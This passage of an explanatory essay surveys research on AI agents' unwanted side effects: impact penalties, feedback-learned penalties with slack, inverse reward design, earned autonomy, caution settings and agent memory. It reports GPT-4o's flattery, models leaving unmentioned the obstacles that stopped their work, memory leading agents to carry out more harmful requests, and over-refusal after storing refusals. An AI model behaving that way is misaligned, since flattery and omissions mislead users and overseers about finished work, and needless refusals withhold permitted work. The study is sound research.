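They add a more specific objection to the future-tasks method. Suppose a second, hostile AI system would destroy almost everything if the first did nothing. The imaginary idle agent could then do no future tasks. The real agent's extra reward is the smaller of the two agents' values, so it is zero whatever the real agent does, and the agent pursues its task without restraint. The formula does have this consequence, even without a hostile AI system. If a house would have flooded without the robot, the robot could stop the flood and then break everything in the house without losing any extra reward.

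The developers of the methods had already conceded part of this. Krakovna and colleagues wrote in 2018 that they had no complete solution and that avoiding the failures they described was a bare minimum. In 2020 they also left the choice of baseline open. Turner and colleagues, though, would reject the premise that an agent should sometimes take drastic action. They want agents to be passive so that people can switch them off and correct a badly written objective, and an agent that may override its caution for a good enough reason is harder to correct. Their position seems better for an assistant that manages a calendar, because such an assistant will rarely need to do anything drastic without asking. The objection about the person in the vat is more ordinary than the one about a hostile AI system, and harder to dismiss.

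Commenters on Schimpf and Fluri's post proposed compromises. One suggested treating the restriction as a starting point that the agent gradually learns to relax. Another suggested that an agent that can't finish without a large side effect should stop and report it, so that a supervisor can decide whether to include that effect in the objective. The reply was that almost every decision rules something out, so the agent might refer nearly everything to the supervisor, who might not understand its plan anyway. The commenter then proposed that the agent learn to predict the supervisor's answers and ask only when unsure. The objection was that a threshold for "unsure" is hard to set, because an agent's confidence in any one action falls as the number of reasonable alternatives grows.

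## Can people teach an agent which effects are unwanted?

An agent that asked a supervisor about every possible side effect would get little work done. It can ask less if it generalises from the answers, so that after a supervisor objects to it dirtying one rug, it avoids dirtying others. *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2020) introduced a method that does this and also limits how much worse the agent may perform its task. Saisubramanian and colleagues tested the method more fully in their 2022 paper.

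### Learning a penalty from feedback

The agent begins with a model that is accurate about its task but contains nothing about side effects. It then goes through three steps:

1. It collects feedback on combinations of a state and an action, such as pushing the box forward on the rug. Acceptable combinations get a penalty of 0 and unacceptable ones a positive penalty.
2. It trains a random forest, a statistical model that averages many decision trees, to predict the penalty for combinations that nobody has judged.
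3. It plans again with two objectives in strict order: first do the task well, then keep the penalties low.

If the objectives were strictly ordered, the second could normally only break ties between plans that are equally good on the first. Slack lets it also choose plans that are worse on the first objective, up to a set limit. If the cheapest route costs 10 and the owner accepts a slack of 15%, the agent may consider any route that costs up to 11.5.

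| Route | Cost | Side-effect penalty | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight across the rug | 10 | 8 | Yes |
| Along the edge of the rug | 11 | 2 | Yes |
| All the way around | 14 | 0 | No |

The agent goes along the edge, which has the lower penalty of the two allowed routes.

Impact penalties instead add a weighted penalty to the cost. With a weight of 1, the totals are 18, 13 and 14, so the agent again goes along the edge. With a weight of 2, they are 26, 15 and 14, so it goes all the way around. To choose the weight, the owner has to decide how many minutes a clean patch of rug is worth, which most people would find harder than saying how long they are willing to wait.

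The agent can also calculate the smallest slack that lets it avoid every known side effect. It finds the best plan, then the best plan that uses no actions with side effects, and subtracts the first plan's cost from the second's. In the example, the slack is 14 − 10 = 4, or 40% of the best plan's cost. If no plan avoids the side effects, somebody has to choose the slack. Saisubramanian and colleagues used 15% in such cases, because the calculated slack for avoidable effects was typically no higher than that.

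The agent will use all the slack it has, even for a tiny improvement. With a slack of 40%, it would go all the way around the rug even if the penalty for the edge were only 0.1.

The example applies the slack to the whole journey, but the formula in the 2022 paper is stricter and limits the loss at each step to (1 − γ) times the slack, where γ is the discount on later rewards. With the paper's γ of 0.95 and a slack of 1.5, the agent may give up only 0.075 at any one step. This guarantees that the total loss stays within the slack. Taken literally, though, it would forbid the route along the edge if a single turning accounted for the whole loss.

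### What each kind of feedback teaches

Saisubramanian and colleagues compared several kinds of feedback in simulated box-pushing and driving tasks, each with five layouts on a 15 × 15 grid. Severe side effects had a penalty of 10 and mild ones had a penalty of 5. The agent could make up to 7,000 queries.

| Feedback | What the person does | Cost | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact penalties | Scores randomly chosen actions | Exact scores are hard to give | Little, if the scores are right |
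| Approval | Accepts or rejects randomly chosen actions | Actions are hard to judge out of context | Strict approval treats mild and severe effects alike, and lenient approval ignores mild ones |
| Corrections | Watches the agent and steps in | Constant supervision | Every action except the correction counts as bad |
| Demonstrations | Performs the whole task | Some time, but no supervision | Every difference from the agent's plan counts as bad |
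| Exploration | Nothing while the agent tries things | Real damage, or a simulator with the right penalties | The agent mostly learns about places near its usual route |

Corrections needed the fewest samples. Exact penalties and strict approval greatly reduced side effects after 500 queries, while lenient approval reduced them less. Even with more demonstrations, the agent did not reliably avoid side effects, partly because the demonstrations didn't cover places the demonstrator never visited. Some demonstrated routes also exceeded the agent's slack.

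Strict approval worked less well when side effects were unavoidable. If one route splashes an empty pavement and another soaks a pedestrian, a person using strict approval rejects both. The agent then penalizes both routes equally and takes the more efficient one, even if it soaks the pedestrian.

The agent explored by taking random actions 10%, 50% or 90% of the time. The results were similar because it always stayed fairly close to its original route. That was often enough, since the places near the route were also the ones it needed information about.

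These tests made generalising easy. In box-pushing, the penalty depended on whether the agent was pushing the box and which of three surfaces it was on. The random forest received exactly those two facts, so it had only six combinations to learn. When the researchers removed the surface from the agent's description of the world, the same description drew an objection on the rug but none on bare floor, and the agent learned much less.

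### Choosing what to ask

A person might be willing to approve 50 actions but to supervise only one journey. Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, let the agent choose both the situations it asks about and the form of the question. It groups similar states and asks about at least one from each group. It asks more about the groups where earlier feedback contradicted its predictions. Then it picks the form of feedback with the highest value of

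ψ ÷ (*V* · *C*) + √(log *t* ÷ *n*)

ψ is the probability that the person will answer in that form, *C* is the cost to the person, *t* is the current round number and *n* is the number of times the agent has already received feedback in that form. A tiny constant added to *n* prevents division by zero. The paper calls *V* the information gain but calculates it as the remaining mismatch between the feedback and the model trained on it, so a low value raises the score.

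Suppose that in round 10 the first term is 1.5 for approval and 1.25 for corrections. The agent has received approval eight times and corrections once, so the second term adds about 0.5 for approval and 1.5 for corrections. The totals are about 2 for approval and 2.75 for corrections, so the agent asks for corrections, which it has had little chance to evaluate.

Across four simulated tests, this method matched or beat simpler rules, such as always using the form of feedback that takes the least effort to give. No fixed order of questions would have worked as well in all four. Demonstrations followed by corrections worked well in box-pushing, but the reverse order was better in a world with breakable vases. The paper also includes forms of approval and correction in which the person states how severe the effect is, which removes the main weakness of strict approval.

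Anand and Saisubramanian write that their method does not substantially affect the task, but their own figures suggest otherwise.

| Average cost of finishing the task | No knowledge of side effects | Perfect knowledge | Adaptive questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| City navigation | 36.1 | 51.4 | 49.2 |
| Room with vases | 36.0 | 54.5 | 63.0 |
| Box-pushing | 39.8 | 44.6 | 46.2 |

In the room with vases, the agent that asked questions had a 75% higher cost than the one that ignored side effects. It added cost and penalty together instead of using a slack to cap the extra cost. A slack of 15% would have ruled out most of its detour and probably left more broken vases.

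The experiments also assumed that feedback was immediate and accurate, and that the agent already knew which forms each person preferred. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) criticises applications of human feedback for neglecting human factors. It classifies feedback along nine dimensions and proposes seven measures of its quality, which cover both how well people can express themselves and how well an agent can learn.

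### Asking which things may change

Zhang, Durfee and Singh proposed asking about features of the world instead of individual actions. As Saisubramanian and colleagues describe the method, the agent first treats every feature it is unsure about as locked. If it can finish its task without changing any of them, it asks nothing. Otherwise it asks a person which features it may change, choosing questions that limit its potential regret from not asking about others.

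For example, a robot might be able to reach a room either by moving a chair or by crossing a rug and opening a door. If it can ask only one question, it should ask whether it may move the chair, because a yes would let it through. If it asked about the rug and got a yes, it would still need permission to open the door.

This method is close to building an authorised set by interview, and it needs few questions. But the agent must already have a list of features that includes the ones people care about. In a later version, from 2020, the agent can also work out whether side effects are unavoidable, and it stops if they are. Stopping is sensible for a robot that would otherwise have to break something valuable, but few owners would want a car to refuse a journey over a side effect as minor as splashing through a puddle.

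### Treating the stated goal as evidence

People also reveal what they want without answering questions. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats many kinds of feedback as choices from a set of options. An agent can then infer the preferences that would make those choices likely. Even the objective a designer writes down can be one of these choices.

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, start from the idea that designers write a reward with particular situations in mind. They assume that

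*P*(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β · *U*)

where *U* is the true reward that an agent would be expected to earn in the designer's test environment if it followed the stated reward. The number β represents how good the designer is at writing rewards. The agent uses Bayes' rule to work backwards from the stated reward to the possible true ones.

In one example, a designer tests a robot on dirt and grass, and the robot later encounters lava. Because the tests contained no lava, the robot would have behaved the same in them whether the reward for crossing lava was −10, 0 or +10, so it should treat all three values as plausible. Suppose each step has a reward of −1, the direct route takes 4 steps and crosses one square of lava, and the way around takes 7 steps.

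| Reward for crossing lava | Direct route | Way around |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −14 | −7 |
| 0 | −4 | −7 |
| +10 | +6 | −7 |
| Average | −4 | −7 |

An agent that is uncertain about its reward still walks into the lava if it maximises the average reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have it choose the route with the highest worst-case reward, which goes around the lava. In simple simulations, this reliably avoided the lava. It also worked when the agent had no lava detector and only received 50 sensor readings per square. Results were worse when the designer based the reward on the output of a classifier that labelled each square as dirt, grass or target. The agent then had to find rewards for the raw readings that matched behaviour based on those labels, and also estimate how uncertain those rewards were.

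The same caution makes the robot avoid a pot of gold that the designer forgot to mention. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected the key to solving this to be asking the designer follow-up questions. Another difficulty is that the true reward has to be among those the agent considers. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), which builds on their model, points out that the agent can also consider rewards a designer could not have written down.

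Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their method to the way people interpret language. Someone who hears that some of the apples are red assumes that not all of them are, because the speaker would otherwise have said "all". The idea seems well suited to agents that take written requests, though the experiments did not test this. For example, a developer who asks an agent to delete untracked files is probably thinking of a project with a version history, so the agent should hesitate in a project without one.

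### Clues in the state of the room

In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) infer what people want from how they have left their surroundings. If a vase in the middle of a busy room is intact, someone has probably been walking around it to avoid breaking it.

Suppose a person who doesn't care about the vase would break it on half of all trips through the room, and a careful person on 2%. After one trip, an intact vase is about twice as likely if the person is careful (98% against 50%). After ten trips, it is more than 800 times as likely. But if the vase stands in a corner where nobody walks, it would survive either way, so its survival isn't evidence of whether the person cares about it.

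The method considers the histories that could have led to the present state and finds the preferences that make this state most likely. It then adds those preferences to the stated reward. In one test, a toy train needed a new battery to keep running, but the designer had asked the robot only to go to a door. Because a battery was missing and the train was running, the robot inferred that people wanted the train to keep running and delivered another battery. An agent with a relative reachability penalty let the train stop, because its penalty treated using up a battery as a harmful change.

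The penalty did better than the inference method when the vase was far from the person's usual path. The inference method produced no evidence that anyone cared about the vase, and the robot broke it. The robot avoided the vase when it had less information about where the person had started, because the inference then included histories in which the person could have broken the vase.

Shah and colleagues gave the robot the rules of its small world and a hand-written list of relevant features. Real surroundings are harder to interpret. A file may have stayed on a server for ten years because someone values it or because everyone forgot it. The inferred preferences also tend to favour leaving everything as it is, while people usually ask for a change. Shah and colleagues suggest that the robot might tell the person about such conflicts and ask what to do.

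### What users said they would tolerate

Any of these methods is worthwhile only if people mind ordinary side effects enough to help prevent them. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021), in *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, give more detail about the survey of attitudes to a robot cleaner and a self-driving car. They recruited 500 people for a preliminary questionnaire about their English and their familiarity with AI. They then invited 300 of them, all over 30, because earlier research had found that older participants were less likely to game a survey. They discarded incomplete answers and those completed in under a minute, and analysed 180 responses for each product. (Saisubramanian's slides give 183.)

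The survey asked whether people would tolerate side effects that did not threaten safety, and how these affected their trust. It also asked whether they would help the system improve and whether they would accept a less efficient result, such as a longer route.

| Side effect | Willing to tolerate it |
|---|---|
| Car drives fast through potholes | 87.8% |
| Robot sprays the wall while cleaning | 76.7% |
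| Car brakes harshly at stop signs | 57.2% |

The average tolerance score, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.06 for the robot and 3.17 for the car. About half the respondents said the side effects did not affect their trust. Another 34.4% for the robot and 42.8% for the car said their trust might suffer if the system did not improve over time. According to Saisubramanian, people were generally willing to help, and giving feedback was the simplest way. They were also generally willing to accept a longer route, especially in the car.

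This supports the idea of a slack but gives little guidance on how large it should be. Saying in a survey that you would give a robot feedback takes no effort, but a real robot might request it every evening. The questions also concerned respondents' own walls and their own bumpy rides. People may be more or less tolerant of effects on others, such as a puddle that soaks a pedestrian, and the survey did not cover the pedestrian's view.

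### Hidden effects, disagreement and danger

An agent that learns from corrections treats every action that nobody interrupts as acceptable, so it can learn the wrong lesson from side effects that people don't see. Suppose a supervisor always notices a mild effect with a penalty of 5, but notices a severe one with a penalty of 10 only three times in ten. If the agent averages the labels, it learns a penalty of 5 for the mild effect and 3 for the severe one, so it will prefer the severe effect when it has to choose between them.

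Late feedback is also hard to use. Saisubramanian and colleagues assume that an effect appears immediately after the action that caused it. If a colleague complains on Thursday about something an office agent did on Monday, the agent has to work out which of several hundred actions was responsible. Sometimes no single action is responsible, since one reminder email may be welcome and the fifth annoying. The method can handle this only if the total penalty is the sum of separate penalties for each state and action.

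Users also disagree with each other. If one person gives an action a penalty of 10 and another gives it 0, the average of 5 matches neither person's view. An agent in a shared office has to decide whose objections to follow, whereas one in a private house can learn its owner's preferences. Choosing the slack raises a similar problem. In the puddle example, the passenger would normally choose how much delay to accept, even though the pedestrian is the one who gets wet.

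An agent should not put its task first when safety is at stake. If the route along the edge of the rug had a penalty of 1,000 because a child was playing there, and the direct route were worse, the agent would still go along the edge. The safe route's cost of 14 exceeds the agent's slack, and no penalty, however large, changes that limit. Saisubramanian and colleagues designed the method for effects that are undesirable but not dangerous, and they acknowledge that dangerous effects may need a different order of priorities.

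Ranking side effects above the task would make the agent accept any delay to avoid a speck of dirt. The planning model allows more than two objectives, so a designer could rank severe harm first, the task second and minor effects third. The agent would then need to know which effects are severe before it acts, and it can't safely learn that by running into people and waiting for a correction.

### When should an agent ask first?

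Asking before acting avoids having to learn from damage, but every question takes someone's time. As a rough rule, an agent should ask if

*p* · *h* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that acting without asking would be wrong, *h* is the harm it would do and *c* is the cost of the question. This assumes that the answer would prevent the harm. If two emails fit a request equally well, *p* is 50%. If sending the wrong one would take 20 minutes to sort out and a question takes 2, the agent should ask, since 10 is more than 2. For a routine action with a 1% chance of causing a 20-minute problem, the expected loss is only 0.2 minutes, and the agent should go ahead. SABench's results on ambiguous requests suggest that many agents ask too little where a question would be most useful.

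An agent's question can delay a job for much longer than the user takes to answer it. If the user is in a meeting, a two-minute question may hold up the job for an hour. An agent can reduce such delays by asking everything it can at the start and leaving out questions whose answers wouldn't change its plan.

Too many questions can also make each one less useful, because people stop reading them carefully. Suppose an agent plans 100 actions, of which 5 would be harmful. If it asks about the 10 that look riskiest, and 4 of those are harmful, an attentive supervisor can stop all 4. If it asks about all 100, a bored supervisor who catches only half of the harmful ones will stop two or three. The shorter list works better, provided the agent can tell which actions are risky.

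## Can a system adapt to a new situation without redeployment?

In online adaptation, an agent changes its behaviour while people are using it by learning when to ask and what to avoid. The alternative is redeployment, in which the developer withdraws or replaces the system and evaluates the rebuilt version before anyone relies on it. Saisubramanian and colleagues argue that moderate side effects often get little attention when redeployment is the only remedy.

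Under the survey's rule described earlier, a system should be suspended, redesigned and thoroughly tested if a side effect threatens safety, but it can stay in service and adapt to milder side effects. Redesigning the reward can make the agent worse at its task or create new risks, so the earlier test results become weak evidence of how it will behave. Adding a separate penalty for the side effect does not change the tested model of the task.

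That last argument is weaker than it looks, because a car that has learned to avoid puddles may take streets its makers never tested, even though its model of driving hasn't changed. The rule also requires somebody to know how severe an effect is, and it leaves out options between adapting and suspending, such as going back to an earlier version or keeping the system away from certain places.

### From moving a rug to retraining a model

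The table lists seven kinds of change, roughly in order of how much of the system they alter.

| Change | How fast it works | What it can fix | What to test again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surroundings | Minutes for a rug, months for a road | Effects tied to a place or object | Whether the agent still finishes its task |
| Permissions | At once | Actions that are risky without a person | Whether people can keep up with the approvals |
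| Instructions | Minutes to hours | Behaviour the model is already capable of | The target behaviour and nearby tasks |
| Stored memory | From the next similar task | Repeated mistakes and missing local facts | Tasks the agent could already do, and its refusals |
| Caution setting | After each observed harm | Too much or too little caution overall | Whether anyone is observing the harms |
| Planning penalty | After feedback and replanning | Known effects that the agent's model can represent | The new plans |
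| Model weights | Hours to months | Missing skills and bad habits | Potentially everything |

Weights are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. The table's order is a guide to effort more than to risk. For example, moving a rug affects one room, while changing one line in an agent's instructions can affect every job it does. The learned penalties described earlier belong near the bottom of the table because the agent has to make new plans using them.

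### Rearranging the surroundings

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein propose environment shaping, which means changing the agent's environment instead of the agent. Amazon did something similar for its warehouse robots by covering skylights to reduce glare and turning air-conditioning units to blow sideways.

The method has two participants. The actor is the agent, which knows nothing about side effects. The designer is usually the user, who has a list of possible changes to the room. They share a description of the environment, such as a map, and proceed as follows:

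1. The actor plans its task and shows the designer some sample routes.
2. The designer adds up the side-effect penalties on those routes. If the total is tolerable, the process ends.
3. Otherwise the designer picks the change with the highest value of penalty before − penalty after − cost of the change.
4. The actor plans again on the altered map. If it can no longer finish within its slack, the designer drops that change and tries another.

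The process also stops when the designer has tried every change or when none is worth its cost.

In the simulated box-pushing task, the penalty is 5 for each square of rug the robot dirties, 0.4 per square for removing the rug, and 0.2 per square for most other changes. Suppose the rug covers 12 squares and the robot's route crosses two of them, for a penalty of 10. Removing the rug replaces that with a penalty of 4.8, a net gain of 5.2. Covering it with a protective sheet reduces the penalty to 2.4, a net gain of 7.6, so the designer chooses the sheet.

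The robot's model doesn't include the rug, so the robot takes the same route after the rug is covered with a sheet. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein call such a change policy-preserving. They prove that the agent's policy stays the same if the change affects only features that the policy doesn't depend on. This is about as close as any method comes to a fix that doesn't require retesting the agent. The proof assumes that the sheet doesn't affect how the robot moves, but a real sheet might make its wheels slip.

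In the simulation, the designer had 24 possible changes and needed at most five sample routes to find a change that eliminated the side effect. This worked even when the robot could not have avoided the rug. Saisubramanian and colleagues noted in 2022 that learning from feedback can only reduce the damage in such cases. Feedback on individual actions did no better than doing nothing unless the robot generalised from it, because a robot told to avoid one action might choose another just as bad.

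Shaping becomes more attractive when many agents share an environment. In a driving simulation with up to 300 cars, the designer added up the benefit to all of them, so filling a pothole once could replace giving feedback to every car. Lowering the speed limit cost 0.5 per pothole, compared with 2 for filling it, but it slowed the cars, possibly by more than their slack allowed.

In the survey described earlier, 74% of users said they would put down a protective sheet for a cleaning robot, and 64% of those would pay $10 for it. For the car, 92.5% said they would install a sensor that detects potholes and limits the speed, although that seems more like a change to the car than to its surroundings.

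Environment shaping can also work for software. The developer who lost 48,000 files could have built the test mirror from ordinary copies instead of 614 junctions, and a script that followed links would have had none to follow. But someone would first have had to recognise that the junctions were dangerous. Environment shaping requires a person who knows about the side effect and controls the place where it occurs, so a pedestrian next to a puddle, who controls neither the road nor the car, cannot use it.

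### Letting an agent earn permission

A person can also change how much an agent may do alone. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, describe an agent that learns this from the people who supervise it. It has four levels of autonomy:

- no autonomy, where a person performs the action;
- verified autonomy, where the agent asks for approval before it acts;
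- supervised autonomy, where the agent acts while a person watches and can take over;
- unsupervised autonomy.

An autonomy profile lists the levels of autonomy allowed for each action in each situation. The agent estimates how often a person will approve, refuse or override it at each level. It then plans its actions and levels together to minimise total cost, which includes people's time. In *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (2020), the main restriction on these plans is that they never use a level the profile disallows.

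For example, suppose a robot receives a penalty of 1 for opening a door, 3 for asking for approval, 2 for being supervised, and 10 for each override. If the supervisor overrides 5% of attempts, opening the door under supervision has an average penalty of 1 + 2 + 0.5 = 3.5. Asking first has a penalty of 1 + 3 = 4, ignoring refusals, so the robot should open the door under supervision. If the supervisor overrides 30% of attempts, the average penalty for supervised opening rises to 6, so the robot should ask first.

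Basich and colleagues use "gated exploration", in which the agent needs a person's permission before it tries a level of autonomy that its profile disallows, whereas ordinary trial and error would have it sometimes act alone just to see what happens. They recommend starting with strict limits where failure would have serious consequences. The right limits may also change halfway through a manoeuvre. In their driving example, a car has to enter the oncoming lane to pass an obstacle. Before it pulls out, it must ask for approval or hand over control. Once in the oncoming lane, it can't safely stop and wait for an answer, so the person has to watch and be ready to take over.

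In another simulation, a delivery robot crossed a campus with busy crosswalks and doors it could not always open. The table shows how it carried out its actions as it repeated the same delivery.

| Delivery | Person acts | Robot asks first | Person watches | Robot acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12.5% | 45.8% | 0% | 41.7% |
| After 25 | 25.0% | 12.5% | 50.0% | 12.5% |
| After 100 | 18.2% | 0% | 0% | 81.8% |
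| After 150 | 12.5% | 0% | 0% | 87.5% |

The robot needed about 275 responses from the simulated supervisor to learn this route, and about 375 when its deliveries varied. All of these responses came from help the robot needed anyway. Most came early, when a supervisor would expect to be busy.

Basich and colleagues prove that the agent eventually finds the most efficient permitted level of autonomy for every situation. The proof assumes that the person's responses are consistent and settle down over time, that the agent keeps encountering every situation, and that it can reach the best level through levels the person will allow. The theorem doesn't show that this level is safe. "Competence" here means the most efficient level given how a particular person responds, so a supervisor who overlooks a side effect will teach the agent that it can act alone.

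The agent also has to detect the differences that matter to the supervisor. If a robot can push doors open but can't pull them, and its sensors don't distinguish the two kinds, the supervisor's correct answers will look random. The robot then ends up asking too often, which is annoying but fairly safe. An office agent could face the same problem if its user lets it forward reports to one client but not to another because of a dispute that isn't mentioned in the mailbox.

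### A caution setting that reacts to harm

Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, adjust a single number that sets how cautious a system is. After each decision the system observes a loss, ℓ, between 0 for no harm and 1 for the worst harm. If a higher λ means more caution, the rule is

λ<sub>t+1</sub> = λ<sub>t</sub> + η(ℓ<sub>t</sub> − ε)

where ε is the target rate of harm and η controls the size of the adjustments. With a 2% target, one full harm raises caution by 0.98η and one safe step lowers it by 0.02η. It therefore takes 49 safe steps to cancel the effect of one harm, and one harm in 50 steps is exactly 2%.

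The guarantee follows from adding up the adjustments. After *t* steps,

average loss = ε + (λ<sub>t+1</sub> − λ<sub>1</sub>) ÷ (η*t*)

If caution can't rise for ever, the last term shrinks towards zero or goes below it as *t* grows, and the long-run average can't stay above the target. A condition called eventual safety stops caution from rising for ever. It requires that some level of caution bring the average loss down to the target or lower within a fixed number of steps, *K*. A robot that can always stop moving might meet this condition, but a car in the oncoming lane might not, because stopping there is dangerous.

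Suppose the safe level is 5η above the starting level and takes effect in one step. The average loss after *t* steps is then at most 2% + 6 ÷ *t*, or 8% after 100 steps and 2.06% after 10,000. This bound holds for any sequence of situations, however much they differ from those in testing, whereas few other guarantees hold under distribution shift.

Lekeufack and colleagues tested the rule on recorded movements of pedestrians, with a simulated robot crossing their path. The target was an average distance of at least 2 metres from the nearest person. A robot that ignored people crossed in 8.6 seconds and came within 16 centimetres of someone, and a very cautious one never arrived. The rule got the robot across in 16 to 17 seconds without a collision when its adjustments were large enough, but with smaller adjustments the robot reacted too slowly and collided. Even in the successful runs, the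 robot came within 1.1 to 1.3 metres of someone, because the target applied only to the average distance.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* applies the rule to language models playing text adventure games that offer chances to lie, steal or hurt people. One model rated how useful each option was. Five weaker models scored the options on criteria such as honesty and harm, and λ set the weight given to their scores. The table gives the results for one game, with ten runs of 100 steps per setting.

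| Setting | Avoidable ethical violations | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| 15% target | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| 10% target | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| 5% target | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the option with fewest violations | 0% | 35.0 |

The rates came close to their targets, and at first, halving the violations reduced the reward little or not at all. But another language model counted the violations, so the rule could only control the ones that model detected.

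Unnoticed harms are the main obstacle to using the method for side effects. If people notice half of all harms, the rule holds the noticed harms at 2% and the real rate is 4%. If they notice one in ten, the real rate can reach 20%. If they notice none, every step looks safe, and the system becomes less cautious with each one.

Late reports are a smaller problem. The paper proves that a delay of up to *D* steps adds at most about *D* ÷ *t* to the average after *t* steps, so a delay of 50 steps adds at most about half a percentage point over 10,000 steps. Random errors in the reports also largely cancel out over time, but missed harms don't, because they all push the system's caution in the same direction. The paper also acknowledges that the method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes. For example, a system that destroys one company's records in 10,000 jobs is still well within a 2%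 target.

Other methods choose the caution setting before release. *CORA* (2026) does this for agents that operate a phone. Each proposed action gets a risk score, and the agent may act alone only if the score is below a threshold. The developer tries out thresholds on *n* labelled examples and takes the highest one for which

(harmful actions let through + 1) ÷ (*n* + 1) ≤ target

With a 1% target and 499 examples, the threshold may let through up to four harmful actions. With fewer than 99 examples, no threshold qualifies. *G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) uses similar mathematics to decide when to stop an agent partway through a job, based on a running record of the harm it has done.

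These methods don't need anyone to observe harms after release, but they assume that future work resembles the labelled examples, and that assumption fails in a new situation. A developer could set the threshold in advance and then adjust it based on reports from use, though people would still need to find the harms.

### Do agents learn from their mistakes?

A caution setting can make an agent hesitate, but the agent can't learn from the setting that a folder leads somewhere else. To learn that, the agent has to keep information from one job to the next. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) defines continual learning in language-model agents as using experience to update stored information, the model's weights or both.

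Most recent systems adapt without changing the model's weights. After a job, a model writes a short lesson from the record, and the software stores it. When a similar job comes up, the software adds the lesson to the agent's prompt. *Learning on the Job* (2026) argues for this approach on practical grounds, because every change to the weights requires a new round of evaluation and safety testing. Its agents could already look up all of their organisation's policies, and storing users' corrections as well raised one model's single-attempt success rate from 24.8% to 39.7%.

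It is less certain whether a lesson helps with a different job. In *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks that the same model had failed three times, and let them learn only from their failures. They tested stored memories, written skills and changes to the surrounding software. All three helped agents with some of the tasks they had failed, but rarely with new ones. Even with 800 household tasks, the agents did not improve steadily.

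One reason is that agents often misread their failures. They blamed the wrong cause in 25% to 53% of the updates that the researchers checked by hand, depending on the system. In other updates, they turned a narrow lesson into a broad one, so that "go back before a new search" became "always go back from a results page". Even when the researchers kept only the lessons they had verified as correct, in four of five comparisons agents did no better on new tasks than agents without any lessons. Learning from successful runs helped considerably more.

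These experiments measured whether agents finished their tasks and did not directly measure side effects. But they give little reason to expect that an agent that has once deleted files through a Windows junction will be careful with other kinds of link. They also suggest a difficulty specific to side effects, since an agent may complete a task in a way that causes harm and then store what it did as an example to follow.

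Memory can also make an agent fail tasks that it used to solve. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports two figures. Gain is how often an agent with memory solves tasks that it failed without memory, and regression is how often it fails tasks that it solved without memory. An average score can hide regressions because gains offset them. If an agent solves 80 of 100 tasks, and memory adds 10 successes and removes 8, its score rises to 82 even though it now fails 8 tasks that its users relied on.

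Some of this loss is due to chance. When Lee and colleagues ran the agent again without memory, it failed 9.7% of the tasks it usually solved. With existing memory systems, it failed a similar or larger share. The researchers also examined 355 failures on tasks that the agent had solved all three times without memory. A model judge traced 52% of them to a lesson the agent had followed, most often one that was wrong.

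Their remedy is to link each lesson to the record it came from, so that the agent can check it. This cut regression to 4.5%, compared with 6.5% for the same lessons without links. The agent was also steadier with linked lessons than with no memory, and its average score rose from 79.5 to 90.2.

*LifeMem* (2026) reports that as a system's memory grows, it becomes cluttered and supplies irrelevant examples, and that sorting the examples into groups reduces this problem. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) found that coding agents were misled by memories that only superficially resembled the new task, and applied good habits in the wrong situations.

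Agents with memory may also become less likely to refuse harmful requests. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, an earlier study from the same group as the work on failures, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) filled agents' memories with lessons from harmless tasks only. All seven models then carried out more harmful requests. On one set of web tasks, the share of harmful requests carried out rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. In a separate comparison, adding the same amount of other text barely changed the results, so the lessons themselves were responsible. Most of them described how to complete tasks rather than when to stop. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports a similar loss of safety from accumulated memory.

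Harmful requests are misuse, a different problem from side effects. Still, agents already tend to act when they should ask, and a memory full of completed jobs could plausibly strengthen that tendency. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, storing refusals made the agents safer but also led them to refuse harmless requests.

Changing an agent's weights can teach it more than a note can, but it puts the agent's old abilities at greater risk. Neural networks trained on new data often lose earlier skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. One remedy, described in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. Another, rehearsal, mixes old experience into the new training. *CLaaS* (2026) uses rehearsal while updating a model from feedback it receives during use. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey, reports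 that models forget less when they learn from their own current attempts than when they learn from other data. These methods reduce forgetting but don't rule it out, so someone still has to check whether the model has lost any skills.

### Two OpenAI models and a robotaxi

Companies often combine quick changes with slower ones. OpenAI did so in April 2025 after an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, as *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes. The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

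The instructions helped temporarily, but the problem came from the training. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and believed that this had weakened another signal that limited flattery. The update had passed the company's usual tests, and a trial with a small group of users had gone well. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but none of the tests used to decide on the release measured flattery, and OpenAI released the update.

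In two of OpenAI's tests, its new GPT-6.2 models were more likely than their predecessor not to mention obstacles that had stopped their work, such as a file they could not find. This is an epistemic side effect, because the user may believe that the job is complete. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, make these omissions much less common.

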